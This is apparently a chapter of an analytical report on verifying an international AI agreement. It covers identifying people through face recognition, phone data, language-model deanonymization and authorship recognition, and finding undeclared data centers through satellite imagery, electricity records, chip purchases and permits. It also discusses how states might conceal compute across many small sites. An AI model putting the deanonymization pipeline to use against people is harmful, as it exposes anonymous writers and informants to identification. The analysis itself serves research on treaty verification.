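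Two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, show how much face recognition has improved. In a talk, NIST's Patrick Grother compared the scores that several algorithms gave the pair. One algorithm from 2014 could have matched them only with a threshold so low that 1 in 500 pairs of strangers would also have matched. With another from the same year, almost half of such pairs would have matched. With algorithms from 2024 and 2025, fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of strangers score as high as the two photographs of Lennon. Liguori, summarizing the talk, adds that someone who steals a template can reconstruct a face from it. An agency that deletes its photographs but keeps the templates therefore still risks exposing people's faces in a theft.

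### How accurate face searches are

NEC (2026), a Japanese supplier of face recognition, reports that its algorithm had an error rate of 0.06 percent, or six misses in 10,000 searches, in NIST's February 2026 results for a gallery of 12 million people. The announcement does not state the false alarm rate, but in a 2021 note NEC gave it as 0.3 percent for the same kind of test. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French competitor, announced that it had taken first place in the searches of police photographs but did not publish an error rate. Grother and colleagues show that one American developer's miss rate fell from 31 percent in 2018 to below 0.3 percent in 2023, with a gallery of 1.6 million and a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

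These rates depend on certain conditions. According to Grother and colleagues, a face search will always succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is reasonable. Even reasonable quality can be lower than one might expect. Their examples include correct matches among 12 million people from photographs of one person wearing sunglasses and another with the head turned 90 degrees.

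Relatives and children are harder to identify correctly. The NIST team searched the gallery of 12 million, which included Mei Ngan, using a photograph of her sister, and ten algorithms returned Ngan as the best match. The scores were weak enough that a strict threshold would have rejected the match, but a detective who looked only at the top of the list might have mistaken the sister for Ngan. Algorithms also often fail to match a photograph of a twelve-year-old with one of the same person taken ten years later.

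Recognizing faces is harder in street camera footage than in police or visa photographs, for which people face the lens in decent light. NIST therefore evaluates video recognition separately, in a test that *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes as a search for people who are not cooperating. A camera above a factory gate is likely to miss more than six people in 10,000.

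Face recognition can identify only people whose photographs are in the gallery being searched, which favors governments on their own territory. A host government already holds identity photographs of its citizens and visa photographs of foreign inspectors. A foreign verifier looking for chip engineers has to build a gallery from conference websites, company pages and social media, and will have no photograph of an engineer who has avoided all three.

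False alarms also vary between groups of people. NIST used border photographs to compare eight groups, divided by sex and region of birth. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced about 200 times as many false alarms as searches for Eastern European women. The gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women, but the extra chances for confusion explain only a small part of the difference. Another algorithm kept the rate for every group within three times that of Eastern European women. Most systems use a single threshold for everybody because they can't adjust it to whoever is in the picture. An American agency that set its threshold using European faces could therefore get far more false alarms than it expected when it searched for Chinese engineers.

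### Gait and phone location

Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. Software extracts a moving body's outline or joint positions from video and compares the movement with earlier recordings. This can work when a face is covered or too far away to make out. It is less reliable when a heavy coat, a bag, different shoes or a new camera angle changes the outline. It also needs an earlier recording of the same person walking, which passport offices do not collect. Gait is therefore more useful for following someone from one camera to the next than for naming a stranger.

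A phone's location history is much more distinctive. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and others studied mobile phone records with the names removed and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in the data (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*).

To name the owner of a record that has been singled out, an analyst also has to know where a particular person was at four different times, perhaps from a hotel booking, a conference program and two camera sightings. The match fails if the person left the phone at home or lent it to somebody, or if the records give only a broad area. Colleagues who ride the same bus to the same shift also leave nearly identical trails until they go home. This may help a verifier, who can use the shared part of the trails to find the workplace and the separate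 parts to identify the workers.

### Why weak signals identify people

In a city of 10 million, a fact that is true of one person in a hundred applies to about 100,000 people. Three such facts, if they are unrelated, will all apply to only about ten people, and a fourth will usually leave only the person sought.

Ordinary records show the same effect. Lermen and colleagues cite a classic finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87 percent of the US population. A rough calculation shows why. There are about 58,000 combinations of gender and birth date if people live up to 80 years (2 × 365 × 80). In a ZIP code with 8,000 residents, most combinations belong to nobody. If birthdays are evenly spread, the chance that none of the other 7,999 residents shares a given person's combination is

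(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87.

The result matches Sweeney's figure closely partly by luck, since real ZIP codes vary in size and people's ages are not evenly spread. But the calculation shows how three facts that people don't usually think of as secret can together identify someone.

Different kinds of signals can be combined to identify a person. A face match too weak to act on becomes convincing if the same person's phone was beside the camera at that moment. In Mexico City, a hacker working for a drug cartel used both phone data and street cameras to follow an FBI official.

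The multiplication works only if the facts are unrelated. If an analyst already knows that someone designs cooling systems for AI chips, learning that the person has an engineering degree barely narrows the search.

### Finding twenty people among a million

Suppose a border agency uses face recognition to compare a million travelers with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and 20 of the travelers are on the list. The system makes a billion comparisons. If it wrongly matches one pair of strangers per million comparisons, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. If it recognizes 95 percent of the travelers on the list, it finds 19 of the 20.

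The agency now has about 1,019 alarms, of which 19 are right. The system's recall, the share of true targets it finds, is 95 percent. Its precision, the share of its identifications that are right, is less than 2 percent. Even with an error rate of one in a million, nearly every alarm concerns an innocent person, because innocent travelers so greatly outnumber targets. This is the base-rate problem, and it gets worse as targets get rarer. With two targets in the crowd instead of 20, precision would be about 0.2 percent.

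Suppose the agency then checks everyone the face search flagged against a second signal, such as phone records. This signal wrongly confirms one innocent person in 1,000 and correctly confirms 90 percent of targets. If its errors are independent of the face search's errors, about one false alarm and 17 true hits remain. The second check loses two targets, but almost all the remaining alarms are correct.

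The last two rows of the table show what happens if the two signals tend to be wrong about the same people.

| Method | False alarms | Targets found, of 20 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match alone | 1,000 | 19 | 2% |
| Second signal, independent | 1 | 17 | 94% |
| Second signal wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms | 100 | 17 | 15% |
| Second signal wrongly confirms half of the false alarms | 500 | 17 | 3% |

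Signals can depend on each other in ways that are easy to miss. A second face algorithm adds little if it uses the same blurred picture, and Ngan's sister would probably fool both. Phone records and faces can also be linked, because a target's brother may both resemble the target and use a phone registered at the same address. An agency that multiplied the two error rates as if they were independent would be almost certain it had found the target when it had found the brother.

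Cameras and phone records can also miss the same people, because a person who hides from cameras will probably leave their phone at home too. This hardly affects the use of phone records to check people the cameras have already found, but it makes the records less useful for finding people the cameras missed. Engineers on a secret project are likely to take both precautions, at least if their employer has trained them.

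One false match per million comparisons is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary system. NIST uses the same setting when it tests algorithms on single pairs of photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, at this setting, an algorithm ranked only 112th among more than 350 missed 1.08 percent of true pairs of border photographs. The best algorithms can work with much stricter thresholds. ROC, an American developer, has suggested testing them at one false match per 10 million or 100 million.

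Searches of large galleries are even stricter. A false alarm rate of 0.3 percent in a gallery of 12 million is about one false match in 4 billion comparisons, if false alarms rise in proportion to gallery size. At that rate, the border agency could expect no false alarms on most days with a million travelers. But if the rate were 200 times higher for the people crossing the border, as it was for one group in NIST's comparison, the agency would again have about 50 false alarms against 19 hits. Good photographs and a well-tested algorithm can therefore solve the base-rate problem, but it returns quickly when either is missing. NIST's example of failure in practice is the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission.

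### Linking anonymous accounts to people

People who avoid cameras may still be identified from what they write. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed years ago that they could link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb using only a handful of movies. Their method needed structured data, such as a table of ratings. To identify the author of ordinary forum posts, investigators had to read them, which took so long that they did it only for important targets.

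Lermen and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and the research program MATS, tested whether language models had removed this protection. Their first experiment covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarize each user's posts and remove direct identifiers such as names, usernames and personal websites, leaving employers, interests and other general facts. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary.

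The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67 percent, and wrongly named 25. It declined to name nearly all the others, so 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent correctly named a smaller share, 25 to 52 percent, and 72 to 90 percent of the names it gave were correct.

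They also tried the agent on people who were anonymous. Anthropic had published 125 interviews in which scientists discussed their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent examined the 33 interviews in which the scientists talked about their past research. It named 11 people, and the team judged nine of those answers correct, a precision of 82 percent. This result is less certain than the Hacker News one, because the team had no list of the right answers and had to compare the interviews with the scientists' public profiles by hand. Still, it should worry anyone who plans to interview employees of AI laboratories and circulate the transcripts without names, because a description of someone's work can identify them even after every obvious identifying detail has been removed.

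For larger experiments, the team replaced the agent with a procedure in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads each person's posts and lists the details that could help to identify them, such as jobs, places, interests and habits.
2. **Search.** The software turns each list into numbers and finds the candidates whose numbers are most similar, much as a face search compares templates.
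3. **Reason.** A language model examines the most similar candidates in detail and picks the likeliest match, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system rates its confidence in each match, so that its user can discard the doubtful ones and choose a balance between precision and recall.

The team tested this by searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. A security service that suspects a particular engineer of posting anonymously would also start with a known person and search for their account. For comparison, the team adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's method to professional details such as employers and programming languages.

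| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With detailed reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99 percent precision comes from the reasoning step. Comparing lists of facts works well for finding candidates but poorly for choosing among them, since many software engineers in one city have similar lists. A model that reads the details can detect that one candidate changed jobs in the wrong year.

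The results also confirm that people become easier to identify as small clues accumulate. In an experiment with Reddit users who discussed movies, the system used only their opinions about films to try to match each person's posts in one community with their posts in others. At 90 percent precision, it found 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In the LinkedIn experiment, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced recall at 90 percent precision only from 68 percent to 55 percent. An employer trying to find out which of 1,000 employees wrote something therefore has an easier task than someone searching a whole forum.

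Lermen and colleagues warn that their test profiles were probably easier to identify than those of truly anonymous users. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they may have revealed more in their posts than a careful person would. The 67 percent figure is therefore likely too high for people who try to stay anonymous. The team argues that the rate of wrong guesses should change less, because a well-calibrated system makes no guess when it lacks evidence.

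That argument is weaker when most of the people under investigation have no matching account at all, which was not the case in the main experiments. Let π be the share of people who have a match, *T* the share of those whom the system matches correctly, and *M* the share whom it matches to the wrong account. Let *F* be the share of people without a match for whom it names an account anyway. Then

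precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*).

As in the border example, when π is small, almost everyone belongs to the group without a match, so even a tiny *F* produces more false matches than true ones.

The team calculates that its system would still find about 9 percent of matchable people at 90 percent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The formula then requires *F* to be about one in a million or lower. But the test included only about 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure a rate that low. Presumably none of them produced a false match at the threshold used for the estimate, but zero false matches among 5,000 people is also compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,700, at which precision would be below 2 percent. The experiments show convincingly that the method works against a short list of suspects, or when investigators know that a match exists,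 but not that a government could search a whole population for a few anonymous informants and trust the results.

### Recognizing a writer

Lermen and colleagues rely mainly on what people write about. Style can also identify an author, and language models seem to have become surprisingly good at recognizing it. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes how the journalist Kelsey Piper tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026 by giving it unpublished texts and asking who had written them.

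Claude identified Piper as the author of a draft political column from a 125-word passage. It also recognized Piper's writing in a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier, but needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel. Two competing models named other writers for the column. Piper ran these tests in incognito mode. In case account information was still reaching the model, Piper repeated the test through Anthropic's API and asked a friend to run it on another computer. Claude named Piper both times.

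Others had similar results. Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). The blog post *Claude knows who you are* reports that the test also worked for a writer who claims to be among the most minor personalities on the internet.

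All these people have published a lot under their own names. When Piper tried passages by friends who had not, Claude failed to identify the writers. It often named other people from the same circle, including Piper, which suggests that friends pick up each other's writing habits. Such a guess could help an investigator but also endanger the wrongly named friend. The model's explanations did not help distinguish good guesses from bad ones, because Piper found many of them nonsensical even when the name was right.

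One reader of the article objected that Piper is known for asking AI models to guess authors, so a model might name Piper whenever someone asks it who wrote a vaguely similar text. A tester could check this by giving the model many passages by other people and counting how often it named Piper. Without that count, the tests show that Claude can identify the right author, but not how reliable it is when the author is unknown.

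Controlled studies of authorship address this by comparing texts whose authors the researchers know. Lermen and colleagues describe PAN, a long-running series of competitions in which software decides whether the same person wrote two texts, using collections of around 100 authors. Researchers in this field try to remove the influence of subject matter, because a program might otherwise match two texts by their topic instead of their style. Piper's tests did not separate subject from style, although the variety of subjects makes style the more likely explanation. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined statistical measures of style with a language model's reasoning and report high accuracy on large collections of news articles. Formal documents may reveal less about people's identities. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in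 which the best models struggled to identify the people involved in court decisions that the courts had anonymized.

An anonymous engineer who has published nothing is fairly safe from being identified by someone who has only a public AI model. The engineer's employer has a much better chance of identifying them, because it has years of internal email from every suspect to compare with the anonymous text.

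Zhang and Zhang also tested a defense in which the system uses its reasons for naming an author to guide a rewrite of the text. This made authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning. But the rewritten text still contains the same facts, which can narrow down who wrote it. If a report describes a delivery of chips that only six people saw, those six remain the suspects however the report is worded.

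## Finding undeclared data centers from outside

Finding a secret data center poses the same base-rate problem as picking twenty travelers out of a million. From above, it may look like a warehouse, a factory or a legal data center, and ordinary buildings vastly outnumber it. Inspectors who get inside can quickly tell what a building is because, as Scher and colleagues point out, server racks and their cooling equipment are unmistakable. The search from outside therefore has to produce a list of buildings short enough to visit. A signal's usefulness for this depends on what else produces it and whether the host government can withhold it.

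### Construction and cooling equipment

A large data center is easiest to notice during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines commercial satellite images of sites that draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts. At a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel, an analyst can usually make out a large hall with a flat, pale roof, the electrical substation that feeds it, rows of backup generators and the cooling equipment. A warehouse may have the same kind of roof, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges and little of the heavy equipment. Images taken months apart also show construction progressing from cleared land to finished roofs. Company announcements about the study's two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, did not always match the images.

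A verifier can take satellite images without anyone's permission, but has to know roughly where to look. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million. A government with its own satellites can search repeatedly, while private researchers usually start from a tip. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI data centers, describes in its *Methodology* how it found some of Amazon's. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, its staff searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. A secret data center in a converted factory would have shown neither freshly cleared land nor a familiar building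 design.

Cooling equipment is the most informative feature of a finished site because it indicates both size and purpose. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and fans, and calculates how much heat they can remove. On a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the roughly 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power supply for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

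Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some sites also have little equipment to count. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as developers pack more power into each building. In China, substations often stand inside their own buildings, which removes another visible clue.

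Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal too little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that satellites can't photograph chips indoors, but says images can confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. This information is probably enough for a treaty search, since a verifier who has located an undeclared 200-megawatt data center can ask to inspect the chips inside.

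### Heat and electricity

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which infrared cameras can measure from a distance. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared imaging especially promising for finding data centers hidden from ordinary cameras, because so much heat is difficult to mask. They acknowledge that a determined state could still conceal the cooling. A warm building could also be a paper mill or a chemical plant. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but for the easier task of establishing when a known data center has started operating. Drones also need access to the airspace, which a government hiding a data center can refuse.

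Electricity records show how steadily a building uses power. Most commercial buildings use much more by day than at night, whereas a data center's load is high and nearly constant. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cryptocurrency mines, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, chip factories and smelters also have high, nearly constant loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A power company can therefore easily spot a constant load of 10 megawatts, but the load alone does not show that a building is a data center.

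Scher and colleagues also suggest looking for the transmission lines that supply data centers. Even public satellite images show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data center. Because these sites can look like data centers, verifiers might inspect every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data center.

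Electricity data are less sensitive than most intelligence, so Scher and colleagues expect governments to share them more readily. But the records come from power companies, and a government hiding a data center can falsify or withhold them. Wasil and colleagues mention espionage as another way to obtain them. A site that generates its own power leaves no such records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that on-site generation may soon look normal, because policies encourage lawful data centers to use it.

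### Purchases and public records

Every hidden data center needs chips that somebody has to buy. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures show who owns most of the chips, but often not where they are.

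The search is harder where buyers are already breaking the law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

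Individual purchases are difficult to spot. C4ADS, a US nonprofit, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, often as small items in large, mixed orders (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Using trade data, it also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, the price in the university contracts, those shipments would contain roughly 440 chips. That would bring the total from both searches to about 500 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS was tracing the routes and did not try to count every chip, but the comparison suggests how much open records leave out.

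Wasil and colleagues propose checking customs and bank records for imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centers need, and for unusual payments to chip makers. The host government controls its own customs files, but the exporting country also has a record of the transaction, so the cooperation of other countries may be enough, which is unusual among the signals. The records may still lead only to a shell company or reseller, unless a registry tracks each chip to its final location.

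Permits are the most detailed public records. An American data center with diesel generators usually needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and capacity of the generators and may include blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI relies heavily on such documents, though it warns that plans change and that many local authorities, especially outside the United States, do not publish such documents. A national government can also leave a secret project out of its public files, so permits are much better for finding a site that a company forgot to declare than one that the government is hiding.

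Epoch AI's database shows what researchers can do by combining these sources. As of December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in use, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent in September, across 86 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an older count of 15 percent of chips. Most of the sites in the database are American, but researchers can also study a Chinese site when they know where it is. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

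Epoch AI learned of most sites from company announcements, news reports, existing databases and social media, and their owners were generally not hiding them, so the 46 percent is not a success rate for finding secret sites. The missing 54 percent does not consist of secret sites either, because the researchers deliberately started with the largest and newest data centers. They believe that those below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of the world's AI computing capacity.

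### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes of data center and expect sites to become much harder to find under about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their results for sites that nobody is trying to hide are below.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | As below, on a larger scale | No estimate | Reliable |
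| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 | Infeasible |

Data centers become harder to spot as they shrink from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs such equipment but fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, where the equipment looks out of place. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter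 shipping container and uses about as much power as a mid-size business, of which the United States alone has millions.

The counts in the table come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought they had probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. The counts also cover only buildings already labeled as data centers. Buildings that merely look like data centers or use power like them outnumber the labeled ones at every size.

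The limit of 10 megawatts comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that labels buildings in satellite images as data centers or not. In a small sample, it found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). One of the two smallest was a university's computing cluster.

Four misses are too few to show that small sites are invisible. A classifier that found half of all such sites would still miss all four about once in 16 tests. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so this classifier could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. The engineering argument about cooling towers supports a limit of roughly 10 megawatts,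 but a treaty should not treat that figure as exact.

Better chips also let a state fit more computing below the detection limit. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and the record for power capacity every ten months. These trends imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months. If smaller sites improve at the same pace, the computing that a state can fit into a 10-megawatt building will double roughly every two years, even if the detection limit doesn't change.

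### From candidate buildings to inspections

Suppose three of 30,000 candidate buildings are hidden data centers, and a sensor flags 90 percent of hidden data centers but also wrongly flags 2 percent of other buildings. On average, it flags 2.7 of the hidden data centers and about 600 other buildings. This gives the verifier a list of about 603 buildings, of which fewer than one in 200 is a real violation.

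The verifier then checks those 603 buildings with a second method, perhaps electricity records, which also detects 90 percent of hidden data centers but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other buildings. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, about 32 buildings remain, of which two or three are hidden data centers. Although the two methods together eliminate 99.9 percent of the candidates, inspectors would still visit about 12 wrongly flagged buildings for every hidden data center on the list.

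The value of this list depends on how many inspections the treaty allows. The next table assumes that inspectors choose at random from the 32 buildings. The first two rows use the numbers of annual inspections that the Soviet Union and the United States proposed in 1963 for nuclear tests.

| Inspections | Chance of visiting a hidden site if the list has two | If it has three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 26% |
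| 7 | 40% | 54% |
| 10 | 53% | 69% |
| 20 | 87% | 96% |

With only the first sensor, seven inspections would have about a 3 percent chance of reaching a hidden site. A second source of data can therefore help more than a large increase in the inspection quota. A third independent check as good as the second would leave only about four buildings, roughly two of them actual hidden sites, so seven inspections would cover them all. That check might be a tip from an employee or readings from nearby sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, though someone would have to place the sensors there.

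The same calculation shows why a country that has kept its promise may still come under suspicion. If there were no hidden data centers, the two methods would still flag 30 buildings, almost as many as if there were some. Governments could infer very little from the length of the list about whether a violation has occurred, so they would have to agree beforehand to treat a flagged building as a reason to ask questions, not as evidence of cheating. Each visit would also expose an innocent owner's business, and a host could reasonably object to 30 visits.

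Thirty-two clean inspections would not prove compliance either. Each hidden site has an 81 percent chance of staying on the list through both stages (0.9 × 0.9), so the chance that all three hidden sites are still on it is only 53 percent. In the other 47 percent of cases, at least one has dropped out before inspectors visit anything.

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a building's appearance and its power use as independent signals. For hidden data centers that may be roughly right, because a disguised building can still draw abnormal power. But hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, their own examples of innocent buildings, have the same chillers as a 1-megawatt data center, and large ones also use power day and night. If the second method wrongly confirmed half of the first sensor's false alarms, as it might with buildings like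 these, about 302 false alarms would remain. Negotiators therefore need to know how the two methods perform on buildings such as hospitals before they can estimate how large a quota must be.

### When a state is trying to hide

The size limits are for data centers whose owners make no special effort to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They say the possible range is very uncertain because researchers have studied concealment much less than detection. Wasil and colleagues identify at least one way to evade every remote method they examine, from remote sensing to financial intelligence.

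A state would, however, have to defeat several detection methods at once for as long as the site operated. Disguising a building does not hide its electricity supply, and an underground site still needs excavation, power and cooling. Seismic sensors can detect underground machinery that cameras cannot see, but they have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. A treaty could also prohibit deliberate concealment, as SALT I did, so that finding a disguised site would establish a violation before any chips were counted. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge underwater sites feasible for a wealthy state but less likely than underground or disguised sites on land, and easiest to detect during construction and maintenance.

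Estimates of how much computing capacity a state could hide start from the number of chips that investigators could trace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for joint US-Chinese control of AI chips. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because the largest data centers are hard to hide and customer records could be used to trace many of the other chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, so the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000. That is less than a third of the roughly one million chips they expect to remain unaccounted for, but enough to fill 30 sites of 10,000 chips each.

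Whether 300,000 hidden chips would matter depends on the agreement. Together, at the speed of H100s, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in a little over three months, which would break even the most permissive training ban currently proposed. The AI Futures Project is less worried because its plan lets both countries keep developing AI in monitored data centers. It calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to produce an AI that would give its owner a decisive advantage. This argument would also apply to the reference agreement, which lets both sides continue too. But it relies on a forecast of AI progress ten years ahead, which is a weak basis for a treaty.

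### A model of hiding and finding

Nuclear inspectors face a related problem, since technology can help states build weapons in secret and can also help others detect that work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models this as a race between two indices. One starts at 20 and measures the technology that helps a state build a bomb unnoticed, including AI that replaces scarce experts. The other starts at 50 and measures detection.

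The concealment index grows smoothly toward a ceiling of 120 because companies keep improving general-purpose technology for commercial reasons. The detection index rises in jumps because governments have tended to improve monitoring after a crisis. In the ordinary case, the index gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In the "moonshot" case, governments invest early and heavily, and the index gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six.

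If *g* is the concealment index minus the detection index, the chance of detecting a secret program is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4*g*)).

The chance is close to 100 percent when detection is far ahead, 55 percent when the two are level, and never less than 10 percent. The moonshot also makes detection respond more sharply to the gap, raising the sensitivity from 0.4 to 0.6. States attempt a secret program at a rate of 0.05 per year, or one every 20 years. In a variant that Allison and Herzog call opportunistic, this rate can quadruple once concealment has a large lead.

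The results are the probability of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

| Growth of concealment technology | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, opportunistic | Moonshot, opportunistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The moonshot nearly eliminates the risk when concealment improves slowly, but hardly changes it when concealment improves fastest and the rate of attempts stays constant. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the latter case better detection would no longer be enough, and governments would have to restrict the enabling technology or reduce the reasons for wanting a bomb. They also find that when concealment improves quickly, making a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's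 size would.

A simpler calculation reproduces most of these results. Detection is almost certain until the curves cross, and its probability soon falls to about 10 percent. The expected number of undetected attempts is therefore about 0.05 × 0.9 multiplied by the number of years in which concealment is ahead. With the slowest growth and ordinary detection, the curves cross after 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years give 0.17 attempts. With the fastest growth, they cross after about 13 months, which gives 0.40 attempts. Both results match the published figures.

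So the model mainly measures when one curve overtakes the other, which depends on index values that Allison and Herzog chose because they seemed plausible. They present the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a forecast, but some of their choices are still hard to defend. They set the slope of the detection curve to match the IAEA's goal of detecting 90 percent of significant diversions of nuclear material, but at the starting gap of 30 points the formula gives more than 99.9 percent. They also note that inspectors largely missed Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but the formula implies a reduction of only about 6 percent, which fits their separate sensitivity test much better.

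The general lesson applies to data centers more reliably than the numbers do. If hiding gets steadily easier while governments improve their sensors only after a scandal, an agreement can go from safe to unsafe within a year or two. But the assumption that detection improves only after a scandal may be too pessimistic for AI, because companies sell better satellite images every year, and a research group such as Epoch AI can analyze them without waiting for a treaty organization to approve a new method.

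### Many small sites and falling requirements

Everything so far concerns a single hidden building large enough to break the treaty on its own. A state could instead divide the work among many smaller buildings. The chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the model, but some training methods reduce this traffic enough for chips at separate sites to work together over slow connections. A state could then spread 10,000 H100-equivalents across 100 sites, with 100 at each, and no site would stand out in satellite images or electricity records.

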